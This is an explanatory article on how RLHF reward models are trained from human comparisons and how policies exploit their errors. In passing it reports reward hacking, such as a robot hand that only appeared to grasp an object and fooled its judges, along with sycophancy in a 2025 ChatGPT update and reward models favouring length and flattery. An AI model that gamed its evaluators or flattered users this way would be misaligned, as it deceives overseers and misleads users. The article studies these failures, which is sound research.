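# Reward models trained on human judgements, and how policies exploit them

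## Why a trained model replaces the human judge

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output of another AI system, such as an answer to a question, and returns a number that estimates how much human judges would like it. Developers train the network on human judgements, then use its scores in place of the judges' to train the other system. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Work on simulated robots and video games made the method popular in 2017. By 2023, it was the main way of tuning large language models before release, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it for their chat models (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

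Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible output. It produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. This process repeats millions of times and needs a reward each time.

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most of what people want from a machine has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A rough formula often fails because the policy learns to satisfy the formula rather than the person. A good answer is no easier to specify, since no known formula over a text's characters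 separates a sound explanation from a poor one.

Training produces far too much behaviour for people to supply all the rewards themselves. Each Atari run in the 2017 paper lasted 50 million timesteps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 timesteps per second. Demonstrations don't always help either, because a person cannot easily show a robot how to move a body that has many joints and is unlike a human's.

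### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to judge a very small sample of the behaviour and trained a network to extrapolate to the rest. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to raise the reward that the network predicted. The software cut pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. It also kept refitting the network to all the judgements so far or, in the Atari games, to the latest 3,000.

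The person saw two clips of one to two seconds each. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reproduced the interface, which had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The written instructions asked contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and added a line or two on each task. For one walking robot, standing upright mattered most, and speed decided between clips that were equal on that. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. A judgement took three to five seconds on average, so a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

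On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 judgements performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 judgements each, and the results were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback beat training on the true reward, apparently because the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so the differences between individual games deserve little weight.

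The team's best-known demonstration was a backflip, a task with no built-in score at all. It took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated roughly 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task by hand and got a clumsier flip. (The judges here were the researchers themselves, so the backflip is weaker evidence than the robotics tasks that outsiders can teach a new behaviour.)

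Christiano and colleagues put the share of behaviour that people judged at "less than 1%" in the fuller version of their paper, but at about 0.1% in the abstract for the conference proceedings. With their Atari settings, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-timestep clips cover at most 275,000 of 50 million timesteps, or a little over half of one per cent. On either published figure, the reward for more than 99% of the behaviour rested on the network's extrapolation alone. Training needed so little human time that it was no longer the obvious bottleneck. They estimated that 5,000 judgements would cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

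### The pipeline for language models

The question "Which city lies further west, Reno or Los Angeles?" might get two different answers. One is "Reno, which lies at about 120 degrees west, while Los Angeles lies at about 118." The other is "Los Angeles, because it sits on the Pacific coast while Reno is inland, in Nevada." The first answer is correct, but many people would give the second from memory.

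Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the steps that became standard for training a model on such questions. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, meaning that it had learned to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of internet text. Pretraining gives such a model a lot of information about geography, but the model might continue the question with five more quiz questions, since web pages also continue that way.

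In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote the answers they would want to see, and the developers trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual reasons for not simply writing more answers. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

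So the contractors turned to ranking the model's answers, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. For the question about the two cities, a contractor would mark either the Reno answer or the Los Angeles answer as better. The developers then built the reward model by removing the last layer of the fine-tuned language model, so that it produced one number instead of a distribution over words. They trained it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.

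The last step was to train the policy on 31,000 prompts for which no human judged any answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true quality that the developers care about. If the reward model scores the Los Angeles answer higher, the policy becomes more likely to give that answer.

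Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model it started as. They measured this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer drawn from the new policy, the answer's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the starting one. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy gives our two answers equal chances and the new one gives the Reno answer nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-logarithm units. If the new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 6.9. The penalty is therefore largest for a policy that comes to favour outputs that were once very rare.

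Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data agreed. But this evaluation relies on the same kind of judgement that trained the reward model, and Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will then tend to coincide. A wrong answer that reliably fools people during training will also fool them in the final test.

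### Two places where error enters

The proxy reward is two steps removed from what people want, and either step can introduce errors. Supervisors try to judge what is good, and the reward model is trained to predict their judgements.

Labelling error is a difference between what the supervisors judged and what the developers or users wanted. Some of it comes from carelessness, as when a contractor in a hurry picks the Los Angeles answer because the remark about the coast sounds convincing. But careful contractors can err too. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors had to guess what the user meant because they had not written the prompts. They also report that any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If the developers had a single standard in mind, at least one of the two must have departed from it on more than a quarter of comparisons.

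Modelling error is a difference between the reward model's score and the judgement the supervisors would have made. Suppose the contractors all check an atlas, choose the Reno answer, and make every other comparison just as carefully. Correct answers to geography questions often contain numbers. A network that rewards any number will fit those comparisons nearly as well as one that rewards only correct numbers, but it will also give a high score to an answer that wrongly places Los Angeles at 125 degrees west. Casper and colleagues treat this as a fundamental problem because, even with unlimited data, many different scoring rules can fit the same judgements.

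The 2017 experiments contain a fairly pure case of modelling error. In some runs, the researchers replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, which rules out labelling error. They also collected all the comparisons in these runs at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward and received no new comparisons to correct it. OpenAI's 2017 account also describes a case of labelling error, in which a robot hand fooled its judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

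A policy in training can exploit both modelling error and labelling error, because it receives only the score, which can rise through either error as well as through better answers. More comparisons, or newer ones, can reduce modelling error. They do much less for labelling error, because a reward model that perfectly predicted the choices of hurried contractors would reproduce every mistake they share. A developer also can't tell from the reward model's accuracy which kind of error is present. The reward models in the InstructGPT work correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in the training data. That is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another, so a wrong prediction may reflect an error in the model or one contractor's unusual choice.

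### The case for judging over doing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for reward modeling on two assumptions: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. For example, most people who can recognise a backflip can't perform one or work out the joint movements a robot would need.

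The paper supports the assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. One example is the problem of finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. In the worst case, every known method may need time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but checking a proposed route takes only one pass. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that a wide class of problems is similarly hard to solve but easy to check (the conjecture that P and NP differ).

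Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues name an exception for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes or no. The question about Reno and Los Angeles is of this kind, and a judge who doesn't know which city lies further west can't mark the answer any better than they could give it. Leike and colleagues respond that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. That works in this example because two longitudes are easy to look up, but the judge still has to do so. A contractor who reads two paragraphs often goes by impression instead of applying an exact test, as the route-checker in the analogy does.

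Learning what to achieve (the reward model) separately from how to achieve it (the policy) also has practical benefits. People don't have to judge every attempt, and developers can switch to a stronger learning algorithm without collecting human judgements again. When something goes wrong, developers can examine the reward model and the policy separately.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that unaided people cannot judge machine code, a folded protein, or the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. For such tasks, they propose training assistants on narrower problems, then using those assistants to help people evaluate the next system. They leave open whether mistakes would accumulate from one system to the next. They call the exploitation of a faulty reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

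Later evidence supports a modest version of the claim that judging is easier than doing. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors. Judging may still be easier than doing, but that does not establish that human judgements are accurate enough to remain reliable when a policy is trained to score well on them, which the method requires.

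### Several rewards at once

The 2018 proposal concerns one system that serves one user. A commercial chatbot is trained to meet more than one standard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI took a pretrained model and applied supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, which by then came from existing models as well as from people. It then used reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. OpenAI considered, among other things, whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them.

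OpenAI did not specify which of these signals came from reward models trained on comparisons, and some may not have. It wrote that each signal "has its quirks", and that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that training produces. No formula gives the right weighting, so people have to judge it. One signal can limit another's errors only while it carries enough weight. OpenAI believes that an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, which it soon withdrew, upset this balance by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

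## How human comparisons become a numerical score

People use rating scales differently, which is a problem if a reward model is trained to predict their marks. Marking out of seven, a strict contractor might give the correct answer, Reno, a 5 and the wrong answer, Los Angeles, a 3, while a generous contractor gives them a 7 and a 5. The generous contractor's mark for the wrong answer then equals the strict contractor's mark for the correct one. The two contractors agree if they are asked only which answer is better.

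For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA asked annotators how strongly they preferred one response to another. Annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, tended to report clear preferences, while the averages from another, Translated, clustered near no preference. The researchers suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators to judge more firmly, though Translated also handled different prompts, which may have been easier.

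In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons over scoring answers one at a time because their labels came from both people and language models, and they saw no practical way to hold all of them to a shared standard. They noted that scoring answers individually had worked better elsewhere.

A bare choice between answers contains no information about how much better the chosen one is. This limitation matters a lot when raters disagree.

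### Instructions and agreement

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate each output from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gives harmful advice), and then rank all the outputs for the prompt. The reward model learned from the rankings. Contractors first had to pass a screening test, which included ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text in ways that mostly matched the researchers' own choices.

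The instructions changed during the project. While labelling training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". So a contractor who followed the training instructions perfectly could still prefer an answer that the developers would rather not have rewarded.

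Clear instructions don't produce full agreement among labellers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI project, gave its labellers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Labellers with a similar understanding of the task still disagreed often, particularly on pairs of similar outputs. Such pairs are common because both outputs usually come from the same policy.

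The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the groups. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on and roughly 70% of those made by the others. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the contractors shared. It is much weaker evidence about the wider public's preferences, since everyone in this test had passed the same screening.

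The InstructGPT reward model's 72.4% accuracy is close to the contractors' 72.6% agreement rate, but that rate alone doesn't determine how accurate a model could be. If 55% of the pairs are toss-ups and everyone agrees on the rest, two contractors will agree about 72.5% of the time, and no model can predict a contractor's choice more often than that. If instead every pair has a better answer, which each contractor independently picks 84% of the time, two contractors will still agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the better answer will be right 84% of the time. Both cases fit the reported agreement rate, so the reward model may have been as accurate as possible or more than ten percentage points short of that.

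Agreement figures from different datasets are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. But they collected three to five judgements per pair, kept only the three closest, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore measures only the agreement that remained after filtering.

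### Recent datasets and the role of AI labels

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons, all judged by people. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience in software engineering. Annotators could search the web but could not use language models, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice.

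SynPref-40M, the dataset behind Skywork-Reward-V2, is about a thousand times larger and relies far more on AI. The Skywork team gathered 40 million existing comparisons from public sources and trained its reward models on 26 million of them. Only about 1 million went through the stage that involved people, and language models supplied many of the labels in that stage too. For the rest, the team used a reward model to check the existing labels. Where its scores contradicted a label, language models judged the pair again, using similar pairs labelled by people as examples.

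The team's own tests suggest that human filtering helped much more than filtering by language models alone. On one round of data, language models alone raised the average benchmark score of the resulting reward model by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. Those who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, which is within the noise, since the subsets of data in this test differed by up to 0.6 points before any filtering. Those who followed the full protocol, with guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants, added 3.2. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the starting model.

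These are benchmark scores for reward models, so they don't directly show that a policy trained on the cleaner data would be better. But they suggest that careful checking is now scarcer than raw comparisons. The Skywork team acknowledges that annotators who must follow a guideline for each pair have less room to express minority preferences.

Developers can also create comparisons in which they already know which answer is better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a mix of 82,000 pairs, of which roughly 50,000 come from two human-labelled HelpSteer datasets. For some of the others, the developers had a stronger language model write a bad answer and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model. If the stronger model had written the good answers, the two answers in each pair would have been too easy to tell apart, and the reward model would have learned little from them.

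### From a language model to a single number

A language model converts its input text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer turns into probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment). A reward model replaces that layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

For a 70-billion-parameter model in the Llama family, the list has 8,192 numbers, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun. Wang and colleagues built their reward models on a model of this size and took the list at the token that ends the response, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. Training normally adjusts the weights of the whole network as well as the new layer, so the list comes to carry more information about what raters like.

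The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for every policy they trained, including the one with 175 billion. Larger reward models were sometimes unstable in training and would have needed much more computation. The Skywork reward models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Producing a score takes about as much computation as generating one token, much less than a reward model needs when it writes out a critique first.

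### The Bradley–Terry loss

Raters supply choices and never supply a score for the network to copy. Training therefore needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a positive strength, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strengths are e^(r_A) and e^(r_B), where r_A and r_B are the scores, then

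P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers.

The developers then look for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. For one comparison on a prompt x, this leaves the loss

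−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the network gives the Reno answer a score of 1.2 and the Los Angeles answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the Reno answer is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the contractor does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 in natural logarithms. If the contractor prefers the Los Angeles answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

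Each vote pushes the two scores apart or together in proportion to the probability the model had predicted for the other answer. In the example, a vote for the Reno answer widens the gap with a force of 0.27 (1 minus the predicted 0.73), and a vote for the Los Angeles answer narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 contractors choose Reno, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The average loss is then about 0.58, the minimum for this split, and it can't reach zero because the contractors disagree.

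The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one over the other. If 99 raters in 100 pick an answer because they find it very slightly clearer, the fitted difference is about 4.6. If 73 in 100 pick an answer because they think it saved them from a disaster, the difference is about 1. The difference therefore measures how reliably raters choose an answer, not how much better it is.

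Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference and the loss unchanged, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 differ by 1, just as 1.2 and 0.2 do. The constant can even differ between prompts, because each comparison involves two answers to one prompt. So if a geography answer scores 1.2 and a poem written for another prompt scores 3.0, the comparisons provide no grounds for calling the poem better. Multiplying the scores does change the difference, so doubling 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4 widens the gap to 2 and raises the predicted preference to 0.88.

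The model also rests on a strong assumption about how choices fit together. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then each score gap is 1. The gap between A and C is therefore 2, which means 88% of raters must prefer A to C. Human preferences don't necessarily follow this pattern. Raters might even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

### Ties, margins and repeated passes

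The loss above requires one answer in each pair to be preferred. In the InstructGPT work, the interface encouraged contractors to rank outputs of similar quality as tied, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training. Wang and colleagues also left out pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Excluding these pairs is simple, but it discards direct evidence that two answers deserve similar scores, so the network has to infer near-equality from pairs on which raters split.

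Some datasets record how strong each preference is, and developers commonly use this in one of two ways. They can subtract a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that a strong preference requires a wider gap. In the example with a gap of 1, a margin of 1 would raise the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. They can also multiply the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" worth 3 has the same effect as three "slightly better" judgements. Wang and colleagues used this scaled version because it had outperformed both the plain loss and the margin in their earlier work. Both methods recover some of the information that a bare comparison loses, but they bring back the problem with rating scales, since a vendor whose annotators habitually say "much better" gets more influence over the score.

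The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are far from independent judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. Each answer appears in eight pairs, so the network had effectively trained on it eight times. The researchers fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The network then reads each answer only once, which also requires much less computation.

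Even with this fix, they trained for only one pass. Further passes quickly made predictions on new comparisons worse, while changing the learning rate by as much as half made little difference. This is partly because a network that already ranks a pair correctly can always lower its loss further by widening the gap between the two scores. The loss is about 0.007 at a gap of 5 and smaller still at 10. If the data contain only one rater's choice for a pair, a network that memorises the pair can become almost certain of a preference that a second rater might not share.

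The last step before reinforcement learning was to fix the free constant. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero. A positive score then means roughly "better than a typical human demonstration", but only roughly, because one shift for the whole dataset can't correct for constants that differ between prompts. Fortunately, the policy chooses among answers to the prompt it has been given, and adding the same amount to all of those answers doesn't change which is best. (Some methods avoid the separate reward model altogether and train the policy directly on the comparisons with a closely related loss.)

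### When raters want different things

All of this assumes that each answer has one underlying score, and that raters depart from it only by chance. But two raters may disagree because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

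In one published example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. High-income students value an answer without the grant information at 1 and an answer with it at 0. Low-income students value the first at 0 and the second at 10. Averaged over all students, mentioning the grant is worth 2 and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry score for that answer is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A policy trained on this score would learn not to mention the grant.

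With only two answers, this is majority rule. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count, named after a well-known voting system, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The rankings match because, at the best fit, the wins the model predicts for each answer, added up over its opponents, equal the answer's actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

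This can depart from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters like brevity and rank a brief answer first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% want moderate detail and rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the brief one last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Answer | Share preferring it to brief | to medium | to long | Average | Fitted score |
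|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

The brief answer beats each of the others head to head, yet the medium answer gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of raters prefer medium to brief, but only 40% do. The error arises because no three scores can reproduce all three head-to-head results.

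The medium answer is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. It is more troubling that the result depends on which answers the developers happened to sample. Without the long answer, the brief answer would win. Raters could also manipulate the result. If those who like brevity claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would fall to 40% and the brief answer would win.

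The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a network that can fit any set of scores. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which restates the Borda result, also reports an objection to the analogy with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of related outputs and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda count is therefore best taken as a guide to which way the scores will lean, not as an exact description of any commercial reward model.

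Some disagreement is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if the hidden context acts like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores normally rank answers by their average value to raters. Ordinary carelessness can act this way. The Pell Grant case is different because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer and the minority cares far more than the majority.

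Changing the algorithm can't fully solve this. Another of their theorems shows that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the order of average values, however many comparisons it gets. The data don't record the strength of the low-income students' preference. Fitting a network to numerical ratings would recover the averages only if everyone used the scale in the same way, and difficulties with scales were a reason to collect comparisons instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to intensity could let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate.

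### Predicting a distribution of scores

A more modest aim is to detect when raters want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which describe a bell curve. If answer A has mean m_A and standard deviation s_A, and B has m_B and s_B, the loss when a rater prefers A is

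−log Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The network can now account for a split vote by widening the curves as well as by moving the means closer together. In another version, the network assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so the distribution can have two peaks. The spread is meant to reflect differences between raters or instructions, and it need not shrink as the data grow.

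They tested these models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't show which standard applied, so the standard was hidden context. The researchers then measured the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explained. With the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure reflects the conflict between the two standards, which the models learned without labels.

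The team also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. A cautious variant scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so an answer that is very bad by some standard gets a low score even if its average is high.

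| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious reward model preferred the harmful response about half as often as an ordinary one trained on the same combined data, but it was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The gain came from scoring cautiously, because using the distribution's mean gave worse results than using a single score. The researchers didn't train a policy against any of these models, so the advantage might not hold against a policy that searches for high scores.

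Caution suits some disagreements better than others. It works for jailbreaks because the developers want the harmlessness standard to take priority. The same rule could count against the grant information in the admissions chatbot example because students disagree about it. A distribution can show developers that an answer divides people, but they still have to decide whose judgement should prevail.

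### Changes in the raters' own state

Hidden context can also vary within one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress, or long exposure to distressing material, may change what raters prefer. In particular, they suggest that strained raters may favour answers that comfort and validate the user at once and put off any practical advice. (Raters' general liking for agreeable answers is better documented and doesn't depend on stress.)

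Suppose that raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a more measured one. If 20% of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall share choosing it rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted score gap between the two answers then moves from 0 to about 0.12. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions won't remove this shift, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions.

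Agreement checks may also miss the effect of strain on raters' judgements. If everyone on a team works under the same strain, their judgements shift together, and a filter that discards outlying annotations has no outliers to remove. Shared conditions also reduce the evidence in the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The figures are illustrative, and the real correlation among raters is unknown.

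The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little has been published about the conditions of people who rank chatbot answers. The proposed audit would use timestamps and, where available, rater identities to look for preferences that drift within a working session, change after a run of distressing prompts, or jump for many raters at once when a vendor changes its policies. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after auditors accounted for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

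Outsiders can run part of the plan by checking whether released chatbots become especially comforting on prompts about distress or loneliness. Finding this would be weak evidence, since a company might have designed its chatbot to behave that way. A more direct test would check whether the same raters come to prefer comforting answers as their exposure grows, but AI companies and their labelling vendors have not made the necessary records public.

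## What reward models reward besides quality

The answer that raters choose usually differs from the one they reject in many ways, so a reward model can learn to reward a difference that didn't affect their choice. Suppose raters care only about correctness, and the correct answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, perhaps because writers who know the answer can give reasons. A reward model that recognised every correct answer could predict every choice without using length. But a model that can only tell long answers from short ones fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would then predict 70% of the choices correctly.

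Reward models recognise some correct answers and use length to help predict the remaining human choices. Training on comparisons gives weight to any feature that improves the predictions, whether or not it caused the preference. Features that are easy to detect have an advantage because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Many of these features are also easy for a policy trained on the reward model's score to add.

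### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that a reward model overvalues length. The standard test therefore keeps an answer's content the same, changes one feature, and compares the effect on the model's score with the effect on people's preferences.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change other things, for instance by tidying a clumsy sentence, so the researchers had the altered answer rewritten again without the feature. They then compared the two rewrites, which should share any side effects.

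The test used 100 pairs of answers for each feature. Four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, scored both answers in each pair, and three people judged the pair, with the majority deciding. If people are indifferent to a feature that the model rewards, the cause is modelling error. If people like the feature as much as the model does, but the developers don't want it, the cause is labelling error. This attribution is only approximate, because the people in the test had not labelled the training data.

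Comparing how often the reward model and people prefer the altered answer can also mislead. Suppose 100 pairs each contain an answer and a list version of it, and 60% of people prefer the list in every pair. A perfectly fitted reward model would score the list higher in all 100 pairs, while a majority of three people would choose it in only about 65. The model would look far more biased than the people, even with no modelling error. A model that favours a feature people dislike is much stronger evidence of modelling error.

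### Length

Length is the best-known feature that reward models reward besides quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, and Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, labelled by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with instructions meant to make it worse.

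The researchers first checked how often a rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the labels. They then measured the correlation between length and score among eight outputs for the same prompt. Finally, they balanced the data by removing pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and retrained the reward models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
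| Accuracy of "longer is better" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the models' scores correlated strongly with length. After the data was balanced for length, the WebGPT model was barely more accurate than chance, which suggests that it had learned little except length, though it also had less training data. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length hardly fell, even though the balanced data did not favour longer answers overall.

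Singhal and colleagues looked for an explanation by following individual pairs of answers through training. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing about them. The wide gaps were mostly in pairs where people preferred the longer answer. When the model scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. A small number of easy pairs therefore seems to have shaped the scores for everything else. A policy rewarded only for length did about as well as one trained on the learned reward, although the judges were language models, which may favour length themselves.

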